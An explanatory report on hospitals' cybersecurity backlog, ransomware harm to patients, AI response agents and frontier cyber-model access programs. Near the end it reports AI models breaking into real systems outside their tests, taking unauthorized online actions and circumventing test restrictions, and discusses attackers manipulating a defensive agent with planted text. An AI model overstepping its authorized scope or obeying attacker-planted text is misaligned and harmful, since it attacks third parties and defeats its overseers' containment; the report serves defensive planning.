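When hospitals cannot patch a device, the advice is to protect its surroundings. In an interview titled *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it* (Zorz, 2026), Davy Preuveneers of KU Leuven in Belgium discusses how to do this. Fortified Health Security, which sells security services to hospitals, similarly recommends putting outdated equipment such as MRI machines behind strict firewalls. It also warns hospitals never to run such equipment on an account that can administer the whole network, because an intruder who took over the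 machine could then reach everything else.

Health-ISAC wants hospitals to retire old systems where they can. Its chief executive, Denise Anderson, said in Health-ISAC's *Mythos-Like AI Tools Raising Healthcare Cyber Stakes* that outside suppliers and old systems "are always going to be the biggest risk". She also urged security teams to plan how they would take devices offline to patch them. This is harder when no other device can fill in, as with the only MRI machine in a county.

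Cost is the deciding factor in many of these cases. Edathumparampil pointed out that health systems run on thin or negative margins, and a replacement bought for security competes for funds with equipment that treats patients. Purchases also take longer because US privacy law requires a contract called a business associate agreement with any supplier that will handle protected health information.

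Waiting for approval to spend small sums can also delay repairs. In one of the Australian cases, the team needed to upgrade an obsolete web browser on some old servers. It planned a week for the task, but the work took 11 months. In both September and October, the team was waiting for someone to approve a quote.

### The fall from 23% to 6%

Fortified's figures are the most widely quoted measure of the backlog. Healthcare Dive reported when CHAI announced its work group that hospitals addressed 6% of their identified risks in the first quarter of 2026, down from 23% a year earlier. *Healthcare Organizations Find More Cyber Risks Than They Can Fix* (Kobus-McAllister, 2026) gives the unrounded figures, 6.4% and 23.3%. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) gives the same percentages but for the first half of each year. The first-quarter dates are more likely to be right, because Fortified's own staff use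 them.

*Healthcare's Cybersecurity Challenge Is No Longer Visibility* (Kirk, 2026) explains that the figures come from client assessments by consultants at Fortified, where Kirk is a senior director. The consultants assess clients on a rolling basis against the Cybersecurity Framework, a set of security goals published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A "risk" in these figures is therefore any shortcoming an assessment finds, such as an unpatched server, a supplier that nobody vetted or an account that nobody closed, so the 6% is not a rate of patching.

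The figures cover only Fortified's clients, and neither Kirk's article nor the press coverage states how many there are. Hospitals that hire a security company may be more diligent than average, or they may have hired one because they were in trouble. Fortified also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since hospitals that find more problems than they can fix are likely to pay a company like Fortified for help. The figures may still be accurate for its clients.

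The percentage of risks fixed can also fall when hospitals fix as many as before. For example, a hospital that knows of 1,000 risks and fixes 230 has fixed 23%. If it fixes another 230 the next year, but better assessments have raised the total to about 3,830, the percentage drops to 6%.

The published accounts do not give the counts of risks found and fixed, which are needed to check whether the share fixed fell from 23.3% to 6.4% only because more risks were found. They do report that critical and high-risk findings rose by 60% at the average organization. If all findings had risen by 60% while the number of repairs stayed the same, the share would have fallen to about 14.6%. For it to reach 6.4% without any drop in repairs, total findings would have had to grow more than three and a half times.

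Some categories did grow that fast. Findings about suppliers were on course to reach six times their 2025 total, and those about identity and access four times. But Fortified rated nearly two thirds of the findings in both categories critical or high. If these categories had caused a large rise in the total, critical and high-risk findings should have risen by much more than 60%. More discoveries probably explain a good part of the fall, and fewer completed repairs may well explain some of the rest.

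Timing could account for some of it too, as with the early Glasswing count. A risk identified in March had little chance of being closed by the end of the quarter, and newly discovered risks are slow to close. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Third-Party Cyber Risks Expose Healthcare Supply Chain Gaps* (2026) lists the supplier problems that Fortified found, which include poor vetting before a purchase and too little monitoring afterward. To fix those, a hospital has to renegotiate a contract or persuade another company to change how it works, because nothing the hospital could install would solve them.

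### Too few people to do the work

Fortified summed up its findings as "visibility outpacing capacity", where capacity largely means staff. According to Cybersecurity Dive's account of the report, many health organizations lack the security staff to track who has joined or left and to open and close accounts accordingly. Traveling nurses and contract physicians make this harder, particularly for small providers.

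In the first half of 2026, 92% of health care network domains had at least one administrator account whose password nobody had changed for more than three years. A domain is a group of computers and accounts that the same administrators control, so one stolen administrator password can give an attacker access to many of them. Hospitals can change a password without a vendor or a patch, but some of these accounts may run old programs that would stop working if the password changed. Someone would have to find out which ones, and hospitals seem to lack the staff time for such slow work.

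New AI tools add to security teams' workload. *Healthcare firms fail to monitor AI tools* (Geller, 2026), published in November 2026, described these teams as "stretched too thin" to monitor the AI systems their employers were adopting. The article drew on a report by DNSFilter, a security company. Like much of the recent evidence on staffing, that report is weakened by coming from a company that wants to sell help to overworked teams.

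In August, Geller (2026) reported in *Experts say healthcare faces cybersecurity crisis* that experts also blamed regulatory failures, a lack of funding and industry consolidation. Consolidation could plausibly slow repairs as well as concentrate the damage, because a hospital group that buys another inherits its old software and has to learn how it works before changing it.

### What an attack does to patients

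Health care had 265 more breaches in 2025 than in 2024, but the breaches compromised 215.5 million fewer patient records, according to Medical Laboratory Observer's *Fortified Health Security 2026 Horizon Report highlights healthcare cybersecurity challenges and strategies*. Most of the drop in records is due to the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which exposed the data of about 190 million people, so the drop is weak evidence that hospitals became safer.

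Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, passes claims and payments between US health care providers and insurers. In February 2024 a ransomware gang broke in, and the company took its systems offline. Pharmacies struggled to process prescriptions through patients' insurance, and hospitals whose own systems had not been breached waited weeks for payment. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress that the attackers had used stolen credentials on a remote-access portal without multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

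The attackers got in through a weak login at a supplier, so faster patching at hospitals would not have prevented the attack, and the hospitals' own security hardly mattered. The attack supports Fortified's emphasis on identity and suppliers, and it is a reason not to treat patching speed as the whole problem.

Change Healthcare's failure mainly disrupted payments and prescriptions. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), published in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*, provides the best evidence of what happens when a hospital itself is attacked. It links a database of ransomware attacks to claims from Medicare, the US public insurance program that mainly covers people over 65. According to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), the number of patients fell by 17 to 24% in the first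 week of an attack and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in the hospital when the attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34 to 38%.

In their earlier working paper, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay studied 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. They compared patients who were in the hospital on the day it discovered the attack with patients discharged during the previous five weeks. Patients in the hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those already discharged, so the researchers made the same comparison at hospitals that were not under attack and subtracted the difference they found there. The remaining difference should be the effect of the attack, provided that criminals did not choose times when patients were already doing worse. Visit numbers, revenue and death rates did not differ in the weeks before an attack, which supports that assumption.

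The size of the effect depends on the comparison group. The working paper found that the death rate rose 0.77 percentage points, or 21%, compared with other hospitals in the same state, though this result was only marginally statistically significant. Compared with hospitals that would be attacked later, the rate rose 1.2 points, or 36%. These estimates amount to between 8 and 12 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients in the hospital when the attack began. The increase was larger, between 36 and 55%, in the 31 attacks where news reports mentioned diverted ambulances or delayed care.

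The working paper, however, found no matching rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some of the patients who died in the hospital might have died within weeks anyway, or the data may be too noisy to show a longer effect. The findings also come from Medicare patients, most of them elderly, and may not hold for a children's hospital. Even with these doubts, it is hard to regard a ransomware attack as only an IT problem, because attacked hospitals treated 26% fewer patients who arrived by ambulance, and their revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44% in the first week.

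Nearby hospitals absorbed almost all of the emergency visits that the attacked hospitals lost, and the researchers found no increase in deaths at those nearby hospitals. But only about 4% of US hospitals suffered a ransomware attack in those six years, so an attacked hospital usually had working hospitals nearby. If frontier models let criminals hit several hospitals in one region at once, as Errol Weiss of Health-ISAC fears, ambulances would have to travel farther, and the study's estimates could be too low.

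## What a defensive playbook has to solve

Members of CHAI's work group have said little about the defensive playbook except that it will show security leaders where to focus. As one example, Brian Anderson, CHAI's chief executive, told Digital Health Insights that an AI agent working partly or wholly on its own could "respond at the millisecond level" to the kind of intrusion that Mythos-class models make possible. CHAI has not yet published the playbook. The detailed proposals so far come from hospitals, government agencies and security specialists speaking for themselves, and CHAI may recommend something different.

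They propose four measures. Faster patching gives an attacker less time to use a known flaw. Limits on accounts make a stolen password less useful. Segmentation divides a network into parts so that an intruder who controls one cannot easily reach the others. Recovery plans let staff keep treating patients if the other measures fail.

### Faster patching

A hospital cannot patch software it does not know it has. On November 17, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) urged organizations to fix a flaw in Java, a programming language that hospitals use. The flaw could let an attacker run commands on a computer without logging in. Inquisitr's *U.S. hospitals patch Java flaw that could allow remote attacks* (2026) reports that CISA warned that other companies' applications and appliances can contain their own copies of Java, which a hospital's software inventory may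 not list. John Riggi, cybersecurity adviser to the American Hospital Association, said hospital teams were searching internal networks, medical devices and internet-facing programs for the flaw.

Once a hospital has found the copies, it must decide which to patch first. CISA advised starting with internet-facing systems. For systems that had to wait, it suggested stopgaps such as limiting the size of incoming data and restricting access for users who had not logged in.

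CISA's catalog of flaws that attackers have already used, which a security team might also use to rank patches, can miss some. In November, more than 100 flaws became public in OpenEMR, free software for patient records and billing that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use. The security company VulnCheck saw the first attacks within 24 hours, according to *Attackers move swiftly to exploit flaws in OpenEMR* (Starks, 2026). On November 30, CISA's catalog still contained no OpenEMR flaws.

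The hospital then has to test the patch, take the system down and install the fix. Hospitals lose the most time in these steps. In May 2026, several health systems told Becker's Hospital Review how they planned to patch faster. Luis Taveras, chief digital and information officer of Jefferson Health in Philadelphia, was setting expectations for same-day patching windows, so that clinical departments would be ready to go without a system temporarily on the day its patch arrived. Christ Hospital Health Network in Cincinnati was looking for applications it could retire so it would have fewer to patch.

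Robert Eardley of University Hospitals in Cleveland thought nightly updates would require fully automated testing. A test program could order a blood test on a copy of the record system, check that the result reaches the right patient's file, and work through hundreds of similar tasks overnight. It would probably miss any problem nobody had thought to write a test for.

The executives were describing plans and had no results to report yet. In October, hackers took down systems at University Hospitals, which had to work without critical systems through a weekend and into Monday (Greig, 2026, *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers*). Greig did not report how the attackers got in, so the attack is not evidence for or against nightly updates.

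### How much time faster patching saves

Suppose a vendor discloses a flaw and releases the patch on day 0, and a working exploit appears on day 1. A hospital that installs the patch on day 30 is exposed for 29 days. Installing it on day 7 cuts that exposure by almost four fifths, to 6 days.

One day is a realistic assumption because the OpenEMR attackers took no longer than that. VulnCheck observed them on honeypots, which are decoy servers it runs to attract attacks. Its findings therefore show how soon attackers tried the flaws, but not how many clinics they broke into. A clinic that kept its OpenEMR system off the public internet would have been harder to reach.

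The attackers stole database passwords and planted web shells, which are hidden programs that let an intruder return later. A patch closes the original way in but doesn't remove a web shell, so a hospital that patches on day 7 still has to check whether somebody got in on day 2.

The example also treats the hospital as a single computer. If 90% of its computers get the patch on day 7 and the rest on day 30, the average exposure is 8.3 days, which would look good in a monthly report. But an intruder may need only one unpatched computer, so the network is exposed for 29 days.

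Faster installation helps much less against a zero-day. Suppose that attackers start using a flaw 20 days before the vendor has a patch.

| Exploit in use from | Hospital installs the patch | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day after the patch is out | Day 30 | 29 |
| 1 day after the patch is out | Day 7 | 6 |
| 20 days before the patch is out | Day 30 | 50 |
| 20 days before the patch is out | Day 7 | 27 |
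| 20 days before the patch is out | Day 0 | 20 |

Even a hospital that patches within hours is exposed for the 20 days before the patch exists, though it can use stopgaps if it knows about the flaw. In October 2026, the maintainers of PHP warned users about two critical flaws the evening before they released the fixes (Greig, 2026, *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*). On the day of the release, working exploits already existed, and the internet company Cloudflare had added firewall rules to block attack traffic (Krebs, 2026, *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*). Some governments took their websites offline.

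Unlike a public website, an emergency department's record system cannot go offline for a day without significant harm. If attackers have kept the flaw to themselves, the hospital does not know it needs a stopgap. Its protection then depends on how far an intruder can get and how well staff can work without the affected systems, so segmentation and recovery matter more for zero-days than patching speed.

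### What hurried patching can break

Brett Goldstein, a Vanderbilt University professor and former chief information officer of Chicago, used to let patches "bake in", which meant waiting to see whether they broke anything for other people. Goldstein (2026), *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, argues that organizations no longer have time for this. He may be right, but waiting worked because other people installed the patches first, and if every hospital installs a faulty patch on the same day, they will all discover the fault at the same time.

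Officials attributed only one of the technology outages in November 2026 to security patching, so the outages are weaker evidence for this danger than they appear. The US National Security Agency (NSA) said that a network it uses for classified information went down on November 17 during "scheduled routine maintenance". *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" after the patching that followed October's PHP alert, and that this had happened at the NSA. The two explanations are compatible, since technicians often install patches during scheduled maintenance.

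The other organizations gave different causes. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug and Apple blamed an internal update. A malfunction in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped departures across the country for more than four hours. Microsoft traced its outage of November 11 in part to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had started deploying over the summer. The defect caused problems months after deployment began, so caution about timing would not have been enough. The Trump administration said it had no indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them.

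Hospitals also rushed to patch the Java flaw that month. As of November 18, the American Hospital Association knew of no effect on hospital operations except the work of responding. That was only a day after CISA's warning, and it was unclear how many hospitals had finished patching. Inquisitr also quotes Karolis Kaciulis, an engineer at the privacy software company Surfshark, as saying that patching so much so quickly "makes systems less stable".

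The evidence that hurried patching breaks things includes one case that an official confirmed, at an intelligence agency, and none yet of harm to a hospital. It is a reason to install patches in stages, starting with a few office computers before the wards, and to keep a way to restore the previous version. Staging might add a day or two, which is short compared with the 23 days a hospital gains by patching on day 7 instead of day 30. For a flaw already under attack, though, even a day may be too long on systems that face the internet.

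### Limits on accounts and identities

An intruder who has a working password may not need an exploit. Defenders usually start with multi-factor authentication. *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026), from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, lists it among a few basics. Michael Waisbrot of UW Health in Wisconsin counts identity among the fundamentals that still matter when attacks get faster.

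The next step is to reduce what each account can do. A billing clerk has no reason to open the pharmacy system, so an attacker with the clerk's password should not be able to open it. Administrators can keep one account for email and another for changing systems, and the hospital can grant the more powerful permissions for a few hours at a time. The hospital also has to close accounts when people leave. The same limits should apply to supplier and software accounts, which are easy to forget because no employee logs in with them daily.

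Strict access limits can delay care in a hospital. A nurse who covers a shift on another ward needs those patients' records immediately, and a doctor cannot wait for the help desk while a patient is bleeding. One solution is emergency access, which lets clinicians open a record outside their normal permissions but logs the event. An intruder could abuse that too, so someone has to review the log soon afterward.

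Account limits do not stop an attacker from exploiting a flaw like the one in Java, which requires no login, but they can restrict what the attacker does next. The OpenEMR attackers exploited flaws to steal database credentials, and how much they could do with those credentials would depend on what the database account was allowed to access.

### Dividing the network

Segmentation begins with a list of which systems need to connect to each other. An MRI scanner has to receive the day's patient list and send images to an archive, but it does not need to reach payroll or the internet. The hospital puts the scanner in its own part of the network, permits those two connections and blocks the rest. It then monitors the permitted connections and has someone try to cross the boundary, because a firewall rule that looks right can still contain a mistake.

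Glynn Stanton, chief information officer and CISO at Yale New Haven Health in Connecticut, recommended segmentation in May because health care relies on old systems that will never receive patches. Segmentation also helps with newer systems, because an intruder who has taken over a receptionist's computer would need another flaw or password to reach the laboratory's systems.

If Anthropic's researchers are right that defenses hold up best when they block a route completely, a boundary with two permitted connections should hold up far better than one with sixty. Hospitals tend to have many connections, since the laboratory, pharmacy, radiology and billing systems all exchange data with the patient record. An intruder could use any of them, and blocking the wrong one may stop test results from reaching a ward.

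That makes segmentation slow to introduce. A hospital can separate its guest Wi-Fi or a few old scanners fairly quickly, but before it divides the systems around the patient record, someone has to learn what each connection is for. A playbook could save small security teams a lot of work by listing the connections that common hospital systems need.

### Keeping care going

If an intruder gets through anyway, staff have to treat patients without the affected systems, possibly for days. Josephson (2026), in *The next cybersecurity test is whether care can continue*, recommends starting from a task staff recognize, such as getting a laboratory result to the person who must act on it. The hospital traces each system and outside company the result passes through and asks where staff would turn if one failed. Greg Garcia of the Health Sector Coordinating Council has urged hospitals to map laboratory,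 pharmacy and payment services in this way before an incident.

The fallback then has to work during an attack. Josephson warns against a backup system that depends on the same login service as the system it replaces, since both would fail together. Staff may manage with handwritten orders for an hour but not for several days. The people who deliver care should therefore practice with the fallback long enough to find where it fails, and then practice entering their paper records into the restored system. Otherwise the record may omit a drug that a patient received during the outage.

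Practice on live systems carries its own risk. Among the causes of November's outages, Goldstein lists a disaster-recovery test.

Hospitals also have to decide in advance how to disconnect from a supplier or partner. Bezawit Sumner, CISO of CRISP Shared Services, which helps health organizations exchange data, described having to consider cutting off a partner before knowing the extent of its problem. Disconnecting a partner protects everyone else on the exchange but can also interrupt their work. Bill Reid of Google pointed out that disconnecting may be quick, but gathering enough evidence to reconnect safely can take much longer. Josephson advises agreeing in advance on what a partner must prove before staff use the service again, and on who can judge the proof.

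Restoring a hospital's own systems raises the same problem. The hospital needs copies of its data that the intruder could not reach. It also has to remove any web shells or stolen accounts before it brings the systems back, or the attack may resume. Some hospitals will also need replacement equipment. Project Lifeline 250, a six-month federal pilot for rural hospitals that began in October 2026, is to supply physical backup devices after an attack.

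### Letting an AI agent respond

Errol Weiss of Health-ISAC has warned that AI-assisted attacks "will outpace human scale defense unless we change how we operate". This is the best argument for Anderson's agent, although the published tests do not show that the agent has to react in milliseconds. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest complete attack on a simulated company network took more than five hours, so someone who saw a warning within ten minutes could have interrupted it. But many hospitals have nobody watching overnight, and for them even an agent that took a full minute to respond would be a large improvement.

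The agent has to observe the network before it can respond, so it would read records of logins, connections between computers and the programs running on each one. For the Java flaw, CISA told organizations to watch for unexpected crashes, suspicious Java processes and copies of Java that should not be there. Any of these can have an innocent cause, but several on one computer, followed by a login to a server that its user has never used before, would be much more suspicious. An agent can combine these clues faster than a person who has to look in several places.

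How much freedom it should have depends on the harm it could do by acting wrongly. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Artificial Intelligence 2026 Guidance Previews* (2025) proposed classifying AI tools on a five-level scale of autonomy, to match human oversight to a system's risk. With a security agent, it may make more sense to classify each action separately, because the same agent might block an unfamiliar internet address and shut down an intensive care unit's monitors. A hospital could divide the actions roughly like this:

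| Action | Harm if the alarm is false | Who decides | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an unfamiliar internet address | Usually little | Agent | Delete the rule |
| Make a user log in again | A short delay, which can matter in an emergency | Agent, with emergency access still available | User logs in |
| Isolate an office computer | One employee cannot work | Agent, which alerts a person at once | Reconnect after a check |
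| Isolate a computer on a ward | Staff lose access to records or orders there | Agent only if another computer is within reach | Reconnect after a check, with priority |
| Isolate a medical device or the patient record system | Possible harm to patients | A named person who has consulted clinical staff | Reconnect in stages, then enter paper records |

Josephson advises settling beforehand who may isolate a service and on what evidence, and this also applies when an agent does the isolating. Someone also has to answer when the agent requests approval. If nobody is available at night, the hospital must choose in advance whether the agent should wait or act. An isolation that ends after 15 minutes unless a person extends it would limit the damage from a false alarm, but an intruder who guessed the rule could wait for the isolation to end.

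Staff have to be able to reverse the agent's changes without the agent. If it has cut the network connection that administrators use to control it, they need another way in, even if that means connecting to a machine in person with a cable. The agent should keep a list of every change it has made, in order, so that staff under pressure do not have to work out which of forty blocked connections is disrupting the blood bank.

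Anderson offered the agent as an example and cited no trial of one. In an independent simulation by the AI Security Institute, called Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra got past the network's automated controls every time, which counts against relying on such controls alone. But the institute was testing attackers, which had a head start, so the result does not show how well an AI defender with the power to isolate computers would have done.

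Vendors' claims call for more caution, because the company that sells the agent also chooses which figures to publish. Response time is easy to measure and likely to look impressive, but a hospital also needs to know what share of intrusions the agent stopped and how many uncompromised systems it cut off by mistake. Those figures should preferably come from a test that someone other than the vendor ran on a network with medical devices.

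Even an agent that rarely makes mistakes could isolate many healthy devices. In a hospital with 10,000 devices, an agent that judges each one every hour would make 240,000 judgments a day. If it wrongly isolated a healthy device only once in 10,000 judgments, it would still cut off 24 devices a day. Reducing that to one a month would require an error rate of about one in 7 million. An agent accurate enough for office computers could therefore be unsafe for infusion pumps.

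The response to an attack on the University of New Mexico's health system on October 26, 2026, shows how large-scale isolation can disrupt care. People, not an AI agent, ordered the isolation. Employees received a phone alert telling them to turn off and unplug every desktop computer and to take mobile devices off the hospital Wi-Fi. The health system diverted ambulances for about two hours and suspended outpatient surgery for the rest of the day, according to Greig (2026), in *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack*. *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it also canceled appointments at more than 30 clinics. The health system runs the state's only Level 1 trauma center, the kind equipped for the most severe injuries, so the diverted ambulances had no equivalent hospital in New Mexico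 to go to.

Nobody has published an estimate that separates the harm done by the attackers from the harm done by the shutdown. Appointments resumed on Tuesday, and by Wednesday the university said all facilities were fully functional and it had paid no ransom. EMS1's *N.M. hospital denies ransom payment after cyberattack diverts ambulances* (2026) reports that the gang claimed to have reached 36,000 systems, but officials said the attack had hit only end-user devices, not core servers. The early shutdown may have protected the servers. By contrast, an attack in March severely limited operations at the University of Mississippi Medical Center, and the disruption lasted weeks.

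The comparison slightly favors quick isolation, but the two attacks came from different gangs, and the one behind the New Mexico attack apologized the next day and claimed to be giving away the decryption keys. Still, a hospital that is really under attack would probably accept two hours of diverted ambulances to avoid weeks of disruption. Diverting ambulances over a false alarm would be terrible, and an agent that could order a shutdown alone might cause that.

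Attackers may also learn to manipulate the agent. One intruder on VulnCheck's OpenEMR decoys described itself as an "authorised lab" while attacking servers in five countries. A security analyst would probably ignore the label, but an AI agent that reads text from the network might accept it and not respond to the attack. An intruder could also fake signs of an attack on the patient record system, hoping that the agent will shut it down. If the agent needs a person's approval to shut the system down, the false alarm should lead only to an unnecessary phone call.

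## Using frontier models for defense and getting access to them

CHAI has promised an offensive playbook but has not publicly defined "offensive". Becker's Hospital Review gives only the document's name. CHAI's web page for the group mentions "defensive and operational practices", and the announcement, as The NonProfit Times reproduced it, adds the aim of "harnessing frontier models for defense". These accounts suggest that security teams would use AI tools themselves, for example to attack their own systems before a criminal does, and none suggests that a hospital would attack anyone else.

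Anthropic also uses "offensive" to mean authorized testing in its *Cyber Verification Program*, which sets the rules under which security teams can use its models with fewer restrictions. Teams need a higher level of permission to develop exploits than to confirm that a vulnerability is real. If CHAI's playbook tells hospitals to run penetration tests with Claude, they will need the higher level.

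### What a hospital could do with a model

The simplest place for a hospital to start is the code it writes itself, such as web pages for patients and small programs that pass results from one system to another. Anthropic sells a scanner for such code called Claude Security. The user chooses a collection of code, and the model lists suspected flaws, each with its type, its severity, the model's confidence and a suggested fix. A person has to approve every patch, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

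Checking settings may help sooner, because a hospital can change a setting without waiting for a vendor. A model could compare the firewall's rules with the connections each department needs and flag rules that allow any others. It could also find administrator accounts with years-old passwords, which Fortified often found. After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI gave affected utilities free use of its models and technical help. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that the utilities' teams reviewed code and settings, developed patches and confirmed the fixes without interrupting water service. Hospitals also need to keep operating during repairs, but OpenAI published no count of what the teams found.

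A model can also help to rank known flaws. An ordinary scanner may list thousands on a hospital's network, and severity scores do not show which affected computers face the internet or run the blood bank. A model that can read the inventory, the network map and reports of current attacks could put the list in a more useful order. It could then look up who is responsible for each system, which is tedious work in a large hospital. It would still overlook any device missing from the inventory.

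For a penetration test, the hospital writes down which systems the model may touch, at what times, and who can stop it. The model scans those systems, picks a likely weakness and tries to exploit it. If it gets in, it records how and checks what else it can reach, perhaps getting from a receptionist's computer to the laboratory. A person checks the result, the hospital repairs the weakness, and the model tries the same attack again. Skilled human testers are expensive, so many organizations hire them only occasionally. A model that costs a few hundred dollars a run could repeat the test after every large change to the network. Old medical devices may crash when anything probes them, so the hospital would have to test those on a spare unit or leave them out.

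The model can also draft repairs. Patch the Planet, a project OpenAI runs with the security firm Trail of Bits, uses it to do this for open-source software, and experts check its work. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports 1,885 issues found in 65 projects and 661 patches produced, of which maintainers accepted 458. That acceptance rate of about 69% is a good sign for the patches' quality, and some of the others may have been awaiting review. But Patch the Planet had produced patches for only about a third of the issues, even with a specialist security firm helping.

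None of this helps a hospital much with the software it buys. Claude Security scans only code that the customer owns, and the vendor of a patient record system normally keeps its source code private. A model can examine a finished program without the source code, and Anthropic expected its first partners to do so. But a hospital that tried this might break its software license, and it would still depend on the vendor for the patch.

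The most useful thing a hospital can do about software it buys is find out whether the vendor has checked it. In the spring, UNC Health was already coordinating with vendors that were preparing updates based on their own work with the new models. Glynn Stanton of Yale New Haven Health told Becker's Hospital Review that close relationships with the companies in Anthropic's program would be important. A hospital could also specify in its next contract how often the vendor must scan its code and how quickly it must fix what it finds.

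### Keeping a testing agent within bounds

A model that runs a penetration test must stay within the systems it is allowed to attack. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, its models broke into real systems outside the cybersecurity tests they were taking. Their usual safeguards were switched off, as is standard for such tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. In its September account, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

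Anthropic missed one of the four cases in its first search, which covered 141,000 test transcripts, Infosecurity Magazine reported. It found no others in a wider search of 481 million transcripts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate independently.

Two other cases had different causes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorized actions online. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models got out by circumventing the test's restrictions, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access*.

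A hospital therefore cannot rely on telling the model where to stop. The network itself has to block everything outside the test, and someone should check those blocks before the model starts, since a configuration mistake made Anthropic's fail. A person also needs to watch the test and be able to end it. Containing the model is harder on hospital networks because they have standing connections to insurers, laboratories and other hospitals. If the model finds a working password for a laboratory company's server and uses it, it has attacked another organization, even if it used only connections the hospital uses every day.

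Hiring a testing firm does not remove the problem. In the three incidents Anthropic reported in July, the mistake was in a test environment that another company ran.

### From Project Glasswing to Mythos 5

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, it named eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, but no health organization. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic did not name them in its announcement. Health executives who complained that their sector was missing could therefore judge only from the named partners.

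Anthropic had chosen partners based on the software they maintain. This made sense because a flaw fixed in Windows or Linux is fixed for every hospital that installs the update. But choosing partners this way did less for the specialized programs that only hospitals use.

At first, the partners' agreements also limited what they could tell anyone else. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, asked Anthropic to reconsider, and in May the company let partners share their findings outside the program. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Anthropic said the partners had wanted the confidentiality. A partner that found a flaw in a product hospitals use could then warn those hospitals directly, but did not have to.

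On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists health care among the industries that the project had not represented well before. Scott Arnold of Tampa General Hospital in Florida called the cooperation between Anthropic, technology companies and health system CISOs "both logical and smart", in a Becker's article that Awesome Capital (2026) reposted. But the new health members may not have been hospitals. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, an attack could affect more than 100 million people, and described many of the newcomers as vendors. A company whose software runs in hundreds of hospitals fits both points better than any single hospital.

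A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but separate AI systems called classifiers checked each request, and those they flagged as related to cybersecurity went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic said the classifiers were deliberately cautious and would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all users, so a hospital security team, whose questions are nearly all about cybersecurity, would have been switched to the weaker model far more often.

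Anthropic soon had to suspend both versions. They were still unavailable when OpenAI expanded its rival program later in June, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI expands Daybreak program, updates GPT-5.5-Cyber, lands partners*. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some US organizations after the US government approved this and lifted export controls on the model. A hospital that builds its testing around one company's model should plan for losing it at short notice.

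In August, Anthropic began offering Mythos 5 in a more restricted form. Claude Security started using it for scans, and security companies began building it into their own products. Their customers receive a list of patches or an alert but cannot give the model instructions. Anthropic reasons that misuse is most likely when a person can steer the model directly.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI announced Trusted Access for Cyber, its program for screening security users, before Anthropic's Glasswing and later expanded the program to thousands of individuals and organizations, CyberScoop reported. In April, OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.4 adapted for cybersecurity, and in May it launched Daybreak.

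Since August, Daybreak has had two levels, Blue and Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends Daybreak Blue to most defenders. Daybreak Blue gives them OpenAI's general models with safeguards adjusted for work such as reviewing code, studying malware and responding to an intrusion. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for cybersecurity and permits exploit validation and security tests. Users need separate approval for Daybreak Red, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*.

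On September 3, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for defenders with few resources, which it aimed to have them use within six months. It gave priority to water and electricity providers, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. That list doesn't name hospitals, but many US hospitals are nonprofits, and elsewhere in the announcement OpenAI includes health systems among the defenders it wants to help. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* warns that registering interest guarantees neither funding nor access. The six months end in early March 2027, so a hospital that waits until the end of December for CHAI's playbooks would have about two months left.

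OpenAI is also running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps state and local bodies defend themselves. The center's members include public hospitals, but OpenAI describes the first participants only as public sector and water system defenders.

### The rules in December 2026

Since October 6, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Mythos models. Before then, they needed an invitation to Project Glasswing. All three levels now include Claude Mythos 5.2.

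| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analyzing malware, confirming and ranking vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration tests and exploit development | Authorized tests of systems such as power grids, and the most dangerous techniques |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Organizations, for up to 25 users |
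| Anthropic's target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently slower | None; reviewed with the US government |

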